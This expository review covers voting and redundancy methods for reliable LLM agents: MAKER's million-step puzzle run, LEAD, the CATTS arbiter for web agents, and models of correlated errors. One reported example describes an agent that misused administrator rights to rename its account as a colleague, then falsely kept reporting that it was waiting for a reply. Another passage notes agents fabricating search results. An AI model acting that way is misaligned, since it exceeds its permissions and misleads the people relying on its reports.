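The projected success rate depends on *p* being about the same at every step. A few much harder steps would hardly change the average but could still make the run fail. At a step where *p* is 0.4 and there is one rival, voting with a margin of 3 picks the right move only 23% of the time, and with a margin of 6 only 8%, so a single such step among a million would make most runs fail.

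Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step had an error in both runs. If the error rate was near one in 1,000, each run had about ten errors, so most errors cannot have come from steps that the model always gets wrong. However, the sample covered less than 1% of the puzzle, so if a handful of steps were unusually hard, it would probably have missed them.

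The full run was a better test because it covered every step. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. Without strict filtering, both were wrong on many more, especially when the researchers used the program that repaired badly formatted replies. Discarding long and misformatted replies removed many of these double errors.

Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. But long replies were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate and did not change the vote margin needed. Removing them helped mainly because they tended to be wrong on the same steps.

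Some shared errors passed the filter. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, more than any other step. Disk 1 had just moved to the first peg, the second peg held only disk 13, and the third held disk 14 at the bottom with disks 11 to 2 above it. The right move was disk 2 from the third peg to the second. In the two wrong replies printed in the paper, the model read the list for the third peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg.

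Both wrong replies therefore chose the same illegal move, but they recorded different positions. One put disk 13 underneath disk 14, at the bottom of the peg, and the other put it on top of disk 2. Because MAKER counts the move and the position together, their votes went to two separate candidates. If only these two and the right candidate received votes, the right one won with 8 to 10 of the 18, and the illegal move received 8 to 10 across its two candidates. If MAKER had counted moves alone, neither move would have had a lead of 3 at that point. Requiring exact matches makes voting harder on other tasks, but it helped here by splitting the wrong votes.

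Meyerson and colleagues kept sampling this step after the vote had ended, and the correct candidate's lead kept growing. They found that the whole puzzle would have been solved correctly even under a weaker rule, in which the first candidate to reach three votes wins. The number of undecided steps fell roughly exponentially after the third round of votes, as the theory predicts. But they report only one full run. A single success would not be surprising even if the true success rate were well below the 95% they aimed for, so most of the evidence for reliability comes from the votes at individual steps.

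The filter and the vote deal with different kinds of failure. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) develop a theory that covers only missing results. They model a system of agents like an error-correcting code, with many small claims and checks that each link a few of those claims. An agent may abstain, a check may return nothing and a message may get lost, but they assume that any result that arrives is correct. The theory predicts which claims such a network can settle.

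A reply that MAKER discards fits this theory well, since it requires another call but can't lead to a wrong move. The wrong votes at step 10,241 don't fit, because they were confident, complete and in the right format. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik explicitly exclude confidently wrong messages and correlated failures, so their results can't show that MAKER's votes are reliable. Their model also has checks that connect several claims, whereas MAKER settles each move separately and never returns to an earlier one.

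### Multiplying large numbers

For the puzzle, the researchers supplied both the steps and the strategy. In a smaller experiment, also with gpt-4.1-mini, they gave agents two five-digit or two six-digit numbers to multiply and had them divide the problem themselves.

One agent splits the problem into two simpler ones and says how to combine their results. Agents can then split each part again. The system generates 2*k* − 1 candidates and has other agents vote on which is best, instead of counting identical proposals, until one candidate has *k* votes. If none reaches *k*, the candidate with the most votes wins. Agents vote the same way on solutions to the smallest parts and on ways of combining them.

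With five levels of splitting, accuracy rose as *k* increased, reaching 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. Since the number of levels stayed the same, the improvement came from voting and the extra candidates, not from finer splitting.

This is closer to how a designer would use step-level voting on an ordinary problem, but it takes much more compute per problem. Five levels of splitting can produce 32 small problems, each with its own candidates and votes. Meyerson and colleagues compare the system with a single agent but not with self-consistency given the same compute. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

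### A known algorithm and a given plan

A short computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi with any number of disks. Meyerson and colleagues say they used three million model calls on it because they wanted a task with a known right answer at every step, whose length they could increase without making each step harder, not because they needed the solution. That is a good reason to test the formulas on the puzzle, but the results give weaker support to their suggestion that the same method could run processes on the scale of organisations, where steps differ in difficulty and often have no answer key.

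A related objection is that the agents did very little of the work. The prompt told them how to choose each move, while an ordinary program stored the position, counted the votes and ran the loop. The researchers say they did this deliberately to separate *execution* (following a plan) from *insight* (finding one). The experiment is therefore evidence only about execution. Cognizant makes the same distinction, describing MAKER as flawless execution of a known plan and naming creative reasoning as the next step.

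A program could also have caught some of the errors. MAKER's filter checks the format of a reply but not whether the move is legal. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on this and other puzzles, uses a program that does check legality. It accepts a move only if the disk is on top of its peg and the destination is empty or has a larger disk on top. This test would have rejected both wrong replies at step 10,241 without a vote, but it would not catch legal moves that break the strategy, such as moving disk 1 anticlockwise. A program that also checked the strategy could already produce the right move, so the agents would be unnecessary. Software tests are a more useful comparison because they can reject a faulty program without containing a correct one.

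Exact matching limits where the method can work. The strategy allows only one correct reply at each step of the puzzle, but an agent writing a program or a report usually has several good options, which can split the vote and let a common mistake win. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another language model to identify equivalent replies, but that model could also make mistakes, which the formulas don't include.

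Some people also object that most real tasks can tolerate a few errors. The researchers answer that some safety-critical systems cannot, and that aiming for zero errors exposes rare failures that an average would hide. Step 10,241 supports the second point, since average accuracy would never have revealed it.

They also argue that agents with small, well-defined tasks are easier to audit and less able to collude. The experiment did not test this, because every voter was a copy of the same model and none was trying to cause an error.

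### Where the same vote fails

Later researchers have used similar designs. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system for businesses that divides work into small actions and votes on each one. It assumes that errors are independent if the calls use different random seeds, and cites the self-consistency experiments as support. But samples from one model can share a mistake even with different seeds.

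Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle. Checkers Jumping starts with *n* red pieces at one end of a row, *n* blue pieces at the other and one empty space between them. The colours must swap places by sliding into the space or jumping over a piece of the other colour, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the researchers supplied the strategy, asked for one move and the resulting position per call, and accepted the first option to lead by 3 votes. They did not use MAKER's filter.

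On the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, erred at most 8% of the time on any step with up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but from *n* = 12 upward, it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps. The table shows how often it completed the puzzle.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One reply per step | Lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
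| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

MAKER's voting rule completed more than a million moves in one puzzle but could not complete 195 in the other. The problem affected GPT-5.2 as well as o4-mini. With a lead of 3, GPT-5.2 completed the puzzle every time with 14 pieces of each colour and 96% of the time with 16, but never with 15. The hard steps differed between models, so a group of different models might have outvoted some of these errors.

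Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, gives the agents slightly more context. It first collects several one-move votes and accepts the result if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. The system keeps only sequences that match the moves already made, and counts each one as a vote for the current move until one option leads by 3.

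This can work because a step may be hard only when the model begins there. On its hardest step with 15 pieces, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that position, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Giving each agent as little context as possible, as MAKER does, is therefore not always best. But the extra context increased token use. With 13 pieces, LEAD used about 7.0 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for the ordinary vote.

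A better filter might have solved part of the problem with less computation. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's main error was to leave out one piece when copying a long row of identical pieces, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. MAKER's filter for the Towers of Hanoi checks that every disk appears exactly once. A similar filter for Checkers Jumping could have caught these errors by counting the pieces and discarding any position with the wrong number. The system could then have kept asking until the model wrote the row correctly. Pushkin and Abbé did not test filtering and say it's unclear how much it would help.

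### Newer models on long tasks

The limit of five to eight disks comes from models released by early 2025, each writing a complete solution without tools, so it should not be read as a limit on current models. It also did not mean that those earlier models had failed to understand the puzzle, since Pushkin and Abbé cite a 2025 report that the same models could write a program to solve it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also found that accuracy fell with the number of moves in the pattern expected from many small random errors. That study used ten disks with shuffled labels so that models could not rely on a memorised solution.

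Newer models still lose accuracy on long tasks of other kinds. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 working through the coding tool Claude Code, scored only about a fifth as high at 13 steps as they did on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Each of these steps is far harder than moving a disk, so the results don't show how many disks the newest models could manage.

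*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measured how often models passed each stage they reached in long tasks in a computer terminal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% on average, and the weakest model tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, passed 74%. The gap widened over six stages, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 completing 47% of runs and GLM-5.3-Flash completing 16%.

If MAKER's assumptions held for these tasks, requiring a lead of 3 at each stage would raise Sonnet's 47% to about 98% and take around four attempts per stage. Two of those assumptions are doubtful here. Agents can complete a stage in many different ways, so the system would need another way to decide which results agree. The failures also seem to be concentrated on particular tasks. Of the 90 tasks that all six models attempted, there were 29 that no model completed.

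## Voting on every action of a web-browsing agent

On most web pages, an agent can make progress in several ways, such as clicking a link, typing into a search box or scrolling down, and a vote counts each as a different option. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested step-level voting in this setting, mainly with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

At each step, the model reads a simplified copy of the page's HTML, along with its earlier reasoning and actions, and proposes one action. The eight possible types of action include clicking, typing, going back and ending the task with an answer. The system samples *N* proposals, groups those that mean the same thing and executes the action from the largest group.

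The researchers used two main benchmarks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, which usually take 8 to 12 steps, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 real websites, and each task takes 17.4 steps on average. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the tokens used per task.

| Votes per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
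| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, the agent completed about seven more tasks with ten votes per step than with one, and twenty votes brought no further gain. On Online-Mind2Web, every increase in the number of votes made the agent worse. With twenty votes per step, it used about 21 times as many tokens as with one and completed over 20 fewer tasks.

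The evidence for the decline on Online-Mind2Web is weaker. A language model, Qwen3-VL-30B, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the researchers ran each setting only once, whereas the WebArena-Lite figures are averages of three runs. Still, a drop of 7.5 points over 300 tasks is larger than we would usually expect from chance, and the scores fell steadily.

Even the gain on WebArena-Lite is much smaller than it would be if the samples' errors were independent. If a typical task took ten steps and one wrong step ruined it, a success rate of 38.8% would mean the agent got each step right about 91% of the time. Taking the majority vote of five samples at each step would then complete about 94% of tasks, compared with the actual 42%. Most of the failures must come from mistakes the samples share or from tasks the model cannot do.

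### Split votes

Lee and colleagues suggest that success fell on Online-Mind2Web because votes split between actions that mean the same thing but look different. Suppose an agent has to find a shop's returns policy. In 60% of samples it uses the search box, typing "returns", "returns policy" or "send an item back" equally often. In the other 40% it clicks "My orders", which doesn't lead to the policy. "My orders" wins the vote because each search query gets only 20%.

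Plurality voting has this weakness on any problem with several valid answers. With ten votes, a typical count is four for "My orders" and two for each search, so the dead end wins. If ties are broken at random, the system picks a useful action 60% of the time with one vote, 49% with five and 25% with twenty.

Each step of the million-step puzzle had one correct reply, so only wrong votes could split. On a web page, several different actions may be useful at the same step, so the votes that split may be the ones for useful actions.

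However, the system had already merged equivalent actions before counting them, so the researchers' explanation holds only if it missed some. This is plausible, because the merging is cautious. A language model compares only actions of the same type on the same page element, and it is instructed to keep them separate if it is unsure. It should merge a search for "returns" with one for "returns policy", but it would never merge either search with a click on "Help", even if both lead to the right page.

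Merging helped a little on GoBrowse, a set of 341 easier tasks. One sample per step completed 83.3% of tasks. Eight votes completed 83.3% without merging and 84.5% with it. Sixteen votes completed 81.8% without merging and 82.1% with it, both worse than one sample. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often useful votes split on Online-Mind2Web, so it remains a guess that split votes explain the results there.

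Popular actions can also be uninformative, such as opening a file that the agent has already read. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) describes a software agent that samples 16 proposals per step. If fewer than two of them would change a file, the agent favours a proposal that differs from its recent actions. Once two or more would change a file, it favours proposals that agree with each other.

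### An arbiter

The system can also ask a model, which Lee and colleagues call an *arbiter*, to choose the action instead of counting votes. The arbiter reads the task, the previous actions, the current page and one example from each group of proposals, then picks the action to execute. It needs no training, unlike most step verifiers, and Lee and colleagues again used gpt-oss-120b. In the returns example, the arbiter could reject "My orders" as a dead end even though that option has the most votes.

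With five proposals per step, an arbiter raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, compared with 22.6% for a single sample. On WebArena-Lite, the arbiter made almost no difference (42.8% compared with 42.4%).

Having ten arbiters vote on each step raised the success rate to 44.6% on WebArena-Lite and 30.7% on Online-Mind2Web, but with twenty arbiters it fell to 42.0% and 29.3%.

An arbiter can also overrule a correct consensus. In one WebArena-Lite task, the agent had to find the "Meat Substitutes" category in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten proposals were to scroll down, which was right because the category was further down the page. The arbiter chose the tenth, a click on "Pantry Staples", and the agent ended up in the wrong category and failed.

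Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in 495 runs by counting the steps at which the arbiter overruled an action that led the vote by more than 70 percentage points. Runs with no such step succeeded 46.9% of the time, runs with one 36.6%, and runs with two or more 29.6%. This does not prove that the arbiter caused the failures, since long or difficult runs give it more chances to overrule the vote and are also more likely to fail.

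A comparison with plain voting supports the same conclusion. The arbiter did 4.4 points worse than the vote on tasks where the proposals mostly agreed, and 4 to 6 points better where they disagreed more.

### Calling the arbiter only on contested steps

These results suggest using the arbiter only when the vote is close. Lee and colleagues measure closeness in two ways. If a share *p*(*a*) of the votes goes to action *a*, the *vote entropy* is

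*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*).

It is zero when all the votes agree and rises as they spread over more options. The second measure is the gap between the two leading options, Δ = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

In the grocery example, the votes split nine to one. The entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 and the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the vote is clear. In the returns example, the typical split is 4, 2, 2 and 2, which gives an entropy of 1.33 and a gap of only 0.2.

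The CATTS method compares either *H* or 1 − Δ with a threshold. If the value is at or below the threshold, the system executes the leading action. Otherwise, it calls the arbiter. With five votes and a threshold of 0.5 on 1 − Δ, a four-to-one split gives 0.4, so the system executes the leading action. A three-to-two split gives 0.8 and a split of 3, 1 and 1 gives 0.6, so both go to the arbiter. At this threshold, the system calls the arbiter whenever fewer than four of the five votes agree.

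The table gives the results with five proposals per step and the best threshold for each version of CATTS.

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Plurality vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Arbiter when entropy is high | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
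| Arbiter when the gap is small | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

CATTS called the arbiter on roughly 40% to 60% of steps. On WebArena-Lite it used fewer tokens than the plain vote despite the extra calls, probably because its runs took fewer steps. On Online-Mind2Web it used slightly more. The best version of CATTS scored about nine points higher than a single sample on each benchmark, and used 4.2 times as many tokens on WebArena-Lite and 5.5 times as many on Online-Mind2Web.

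The 47.9% figure is probably too high, because the researchers tried seven thresholds on the same tasks and reported the best one. With five votes, 1 − Δ can be 0.4 or 0.6 but nothing in between, so thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 give exactly the same rule. The difference between their scores, 45.5% and 47.9%, amounts to four tasks and can only be chance. The average over all seven thresholds was 45.6%, still about three points better than the plain vote.

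CATTS also beat voting with other models on WebArena-Lite. With Qwen3.5-122B, a single sample and a vote of five both scored 34.5%, an arbiter at every step scored 35.8%, and CATTS scored 40.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the vote scored 42.2% and CATTS scored 44.0%. On GoBrowse, which leaves less room for improvement, CATTS with gpt-oss-120b raised success from 88.0% to 90.4% and used 23% fewer tokens than a vote of ten.

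### Voting over whole runs

Voting on the final answers of whole runs avoids some of this splitting. An agent that searched for "returns" and one that clicked "Help" may both report that customers have 30 days to return an item.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* tested this with up to four runs per task. The table shows its results for search tasks, in which agents look for information on the web.

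| Model | One run | Vote over four runs | At least one of four runs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-Next | 18.6% | 26.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.6% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.6% | 34.6% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.6% | 18.9% | 22.6% |

Voting improved all five models, but it missed some tasks that at least one run had solved. All five improved even when they went from one run to two, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 26.6% to 33.7%. Counting votes can't explain this part of the gain, because two runs either agree or tie, and ties go to the first answer listed, so the vote should do no better than one run. The model that groups the answers may be choosing the more plausible one, or ignoring runs that ended without an answer.

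The study also reports "majority voting" for coding, but there the vote is a count of how many runs passed the benchmark's tests, so a task counts as failed if two of three programs fail. A working system could not use this rule because it would have to run those tests, and if it could, it would keep the program that passed.

With more runs, voting can miss many of the correct answers that the agents find. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran each agent eight times on questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web. GLM-4.7-Flash was right in 27.4% of single runs, and voting over eight runs raised this to 32.7%, but at least one of the eight runs was right on 59% of questions.

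Weighting each vote by the agent's stated confidence raised accuracy considerably, to 50.7%, possibly because agents that fail to find an answer often state low confidence in their guesses. The researchers' own method, AggAgent, has another agent search the eight transcripts and write a final answer. It reached 56.0%, and this step added only 5.7% on average to the cost of the runs.

*TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) used a small trained model to pick one of 16 finished runs by comparing the evidence found in each. This method averaged 78.6% accuracy across three search benchmarks, 3.1 points more than voting. The gain over voting is smaller here, perhaps because the vote was already right on about three-quarters of the questions.

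None of these experiments compares voting on whole runs with voting on each action for the same tasks, so they do not show which is better for web agents. Whole-run voting needs short final answers to compare. Lee, Yen and colleagues could not use it for research reports or questions with several answers, and it is equally unsuitable for tasks such as changing a delivery address. A model can instead judge which run went best. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) uses this approach but notes that judging a complete run is difficult.

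### Actions that cannot be undone

Voting on each action is safer than voting on the final answer when a task changes something in the outside world, unless the designer can give every agent its own copy of the site. For example, if eight agents each buy a train ticket on the live site before voting, the customer pays for eight tickets, whereas if they vote on each action, the system clicks "Pay" once.

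Voting on every action also lets the system check each one before taking it. A designer could require a larger vote lead for "Pay" than for "Scroll down". CATTS does not do this, because its threshold depends only on how much the votes disagree, not on how serious a mistake would be.

A wrong action can be hard to undo once the system has executed it. *WebOperator* (2025), a method that lets web agents explore several paths, describes earlier methods that reset the site and replay every action up to the point where the agent will resume. That works on a test site but not on a real shop. Replaying the same actions may also lead to a different page. WebOperator therefore tries the replay in a second browser tab and checks the result before it continues. This protects the agent's place on the site, but it cannot recall a message or cancel a payment.

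Repeating an action can do harm too. If a payment succeeds but the confirmation never loads, the next set of agents sees an unpaid order and may vote unanimously to pay again. More votes would not help, because every agent sees the same misleading page. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, attaching a unique key to each request cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, because the receiving service could recognise a repeat.

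### Where errors enter

Votes on actions can only correct a mistake at the step where it happens. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for that step in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of which used tools to answer questions. In the runs with numbered steps, the mistake occurred a median of 18% of the way through, or around the third step of a 17-step task. The failure became visible after a median of another 67% of the run.

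In 42% of the runs, an agent made a bad decision although it had the information it needed, and in 26% it made something up, such as the result of a search it had never carried out. Only a minority of these errors were wrong clicks. The false belief then stayed in the agents' plan or notes. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

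When agents vote on each action, they all continue from the same history, so if that history contains a false belief, they are all likely to rely on it. When agents run separately, one agent's early mistake does not affect the others.

CATTS may use its extra computation too late to prevent early errors. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues found that failed runs had higher vote entropy than successful ones, and that the difference grew at later steps. Some of that late disagreement may result from an earlier error on which the agents had agreed, in which case the arbiter would act only after the error had affected the run. Neither group tested this, but a designer could do so by adding votes or an arbiter only in the first few steps.

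Wang, Wen and colleagues judge that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated the error.

Claude, a language model, produced these figures by reading each run and applying a written set of rules. No person checked a sample of its work, but in 59% of the runs that already had a human label for the error's location, Claude placed the error within one step of that label. None of the runs changed an outside system, so the figures don't measure how often agents cause irreversible harm.

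One reported example comes from a simulated software company. An agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Voting on each action might have prevented the renaming if most of the samples had proposed something else. Resetting the agent afterwards would not have restored the account's original name.

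## When voters make the same mistakes

Most of the calculations so far assumed that agents err independently. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured how far from independent their errors can be. People on a prediction market bet on future events, and someone must decide what happened before the market can pay the winners. Kota had three models decide the outcomes of 1,189 yes-or-no questions from the exchange Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables.

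The three models alone were right 82.4%, 81.2% and 82.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. It was right 82.9% of the time, or on six more questions than the best single model. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy to 83.4%, another six questions. Kota calls this one-point gain over the best model significant but reports no statistical test.

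All three models were wrong on 114 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about seven. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both models always fail on the same questions.

Kota gave every model the same articles, up to ten per question, to compare their reasoning rather than their searches. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten articles mentioned him, and all three models answered no. Another asked whether a budget bill would become law and cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The articles pointed to cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered no because no article confirmed that the bill had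 been signed. The first mistake came from missing evidence and the second from interpreting the evidence too cautiously. Voting could not correct either one because all three models agreed.

A version with debate scored only 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident but wrong arguments. But the models changed only 88 answers after reading each other's, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so most of the drop must have a different cause.

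### A common shock

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a simple model of shared errors. Each agent errs with probability *ε*. With probability *ρ*, a single random draw decides whether all the agents are right or all are wrong. Otherwise, each agent gets its own draw. This is the *common-shock model*, and *ρ* is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. A majority of *N* agents is wrong with probability

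*ρε* + (1 − *ρ*) · *B*(*N*, *ε*),

where *B*(*N*, *ε*) is the probability that more than half of *N* independent agents err. If *ε* is below one half, *B* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, but *ρε* stays the same however many agents vote.

For the prediction-market panel, *ε* is about 0.18 and *ρ* averages 0.60. With these values, the model gives an error rate of 14.2% for three agents, 12.5% for five and 11.1% for eleven, and no number of agents can bring it below 10.8%. The real panel of three had an error rate of 17.1%. The model predicts about 131 questions on which all three agents are wrong and 38 on which exactly two are, but the actual numbers were 114 and 89. The model does not allow for causes of error that mislead two agents but not the third, which often occurred in the real panel.

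Anchan and Sen also compare voting over many short attempts with giving one agent the whole thinking budget. With enough attempts, voting is more accurate if *ρε* is lower than the error rate a single agent would still have with unlimited thinking. If a short attempt is wrong 16% of the time and an agent with unlimited thinking is wrong 8% of the time, voting is more accurate when *ρ* is below about 0.5.

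### The same correlation with different limits

The correlation alone does not determine how accurate a large vote can be. Suppose two groups of agents answer yes-or-no questions, and agents in both groups err 20% of the time on average. In the first group, they err 5% of the time on half of the questions and 35% on the other half. In the second, they err 15% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 65% on the rest. The correlation is 0.14 in both groups. A large enough vote gets every question right in the first group, because each agent is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. In the second, it gets the hardest tenth wrong. The common-shock model with the same *ε* and *ρ* gives a limiting error rate of 2.8%.

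Anchan and Sen prove that, for agents like these, the error rate of a very large vote can lie anywhere between zero and

*ρε*(1 − *ε*) / (*ρε*(1 − *ε*) + (½ − *ε*)²),

which is 20% in this example. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general condition. Shared causes limit a vote's accuracy only if they sometimes make the agents more likely to be wrong than right. If they never do, voting still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

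This also affects how to interpret figures for the "effective number of voters", such as those for agents after a debate. According to *Odds Law*, at a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand agents is only about as stable as that of ten independent ones. At 0.14, the limit is about seven. Yet a large vote in the first group is always right, while a vote of seven independent voters with 80% accuracy would sometimes be wrong.

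### Shared errors over many steps

When agents vote at every step, a shared error can occur at any of them. If each agent errs once in a thousand steps and *ρ* is only 0.01, a shared error occurs once in 100,000 steps. Over a million steps we should expect about ten, and the chance of having none is about one in 22,000. Extra votes do not prevent these errors. Requiring a larger vote margin does not prevent them either if the agents all choose the same wrong option, because that option will reach any margin.

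A system that finishes a million steps without an error must therefore make very few shared errors that voting cannot correct. Anchan and Sen estimate that it can have at most about one failed vote per million steps. Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle run met this requirement with agents that erred about once in a thousand moves. If three failed votes had been expected in the run, the chance of seeing none would have been only 5%. Its success is good evidence that failed votes were rarer than about three per million steps, which in the common-shock model means *ρ* was below about 0.003.

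The run does not show that the agents' errors were independent. Several agents made mistakes on some steps, such as step 10,241, but the vote was still correct, unlike on the hardest steps of Checkers Jumping.

Shared errors also matter on short tasks. In the ten-step example, eleven agents that were each right 90% of the time at every step solved the problem with probability 0.997 by voting on each step. That probability falls to 0.90 with *ρ* = 0.1 and to 0.74 with *ρ* = 0.3, because step-level voting removes only the errors that agents do not share. Voting on final answers cannot do better, because a shared error at any step makes every chain wrong.

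### When unanimous votes are wrong

Agents may share errors more often on some cases than on others. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They estimated the correlation between models' errors separately for good cases, which the models should accept, and bad cases, which they should reject.

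Among open models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 for good cases and 0.60 for bad ones, though the gap was much larger for some pairs of models. These figures are not directly comparable with Kota's, because they describe the hidden scores that Li and Hai assume lie behind each vote. In Li and Hai's model, if a typical agent is right 80% of the time, a vote among an unlimited number of agents with correlations in the measured range would still be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time.

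If agents share errors more often on bad cases, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a divided vote. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, give an example with nine voters and invented error rates. If each voter errs independently 20% of the time, the majority errs 2% of the time. If a shared failure raises each voter's error rate to 80% in 10% of cases, the majority errs 11.6% of the time overall.

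When voters err 90% of the time during a shared failure, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. If a reliable verifier checks the close votes, 10.0% of verdicts are still wrong, compared with 9.4% if it checks the same number of votes at random. Checking unanimous votes first leaves 6.7% wrong.

In Kota's data, unanimous votes were still right more often than two-to-one votes (88% compared with 58%), so checking a divided vote was more likely to find an error. However, 114 of the 203 wrong verdicts were unanimous, and a system that checked only divided votes would have missed them. The models' stated confidence helped to identify which unanimous votes were doubtful. Unanimous votes were right 98% of the time when average confidence was high and 75% when it was low.

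A designer can also change how many approvals the system requires. Li and Hai scored committees by the cost of their wrong decisions. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.3. Most of the improvement came from choosing the threshold according to the costs, which reduced the loss to 52.5 even when errors were assumed to be independent. Accounting for correlation between errors reduced it further, to 50.8.

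### What redundancy bought

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read safety pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the hazard codes for each chemical. The system kept every code that a majority reported. Each model read the pages for nine chemicals ten times.

GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 readings, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 90. The vote failed once in 90 and corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. Voting would have greatly helped a designer who did not know which model was best, but it would not have improved on GPT-5-mini alone.

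The study provides little evidence about shared errors. If errors were independent, two models should have failed together about three times, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures involved one chemical and Qwen's involved three others, and with so few chemicals, this lack of overlap could easily happen by chance.

The one failed vote came after a server error lost Gemini's reply. The other two models then had to agree on every code, and Qwen left one out. The program that combines the votes can also fail, and adding more voters does not prevent this. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that if this program failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone. A simple counting program should be far more reliable than that, but a language model that groups similar answers may not be.

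### Misspelled questions

Voters on a question usually read the same text, so a flaw in it can mislead them all. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* tested this by adding stray punctuation or spelling mistakes to maths problems. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered each problem up to 25 times.

In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. In the misspelled version, a model misread the problem as saying that the ducks ate the three eggs, ignored the four used for baking and answered $26.

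Average accuracy across all conditions rose from 65.8% with one sample to 77.4% with 25. But accuracy on questions with misspellings taken from Wikipedia's editing history stayed about eight points below accuracy on clean questions, however many samples voted. Five to ten samples removed most of the damage from stray punctuation, and extra samples also reduced the effect of noise on the easier benchmarks. The researchers suggest that misspellings push every sample towards the same mistake, but they did not measure the correlation between samples.

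### Different models

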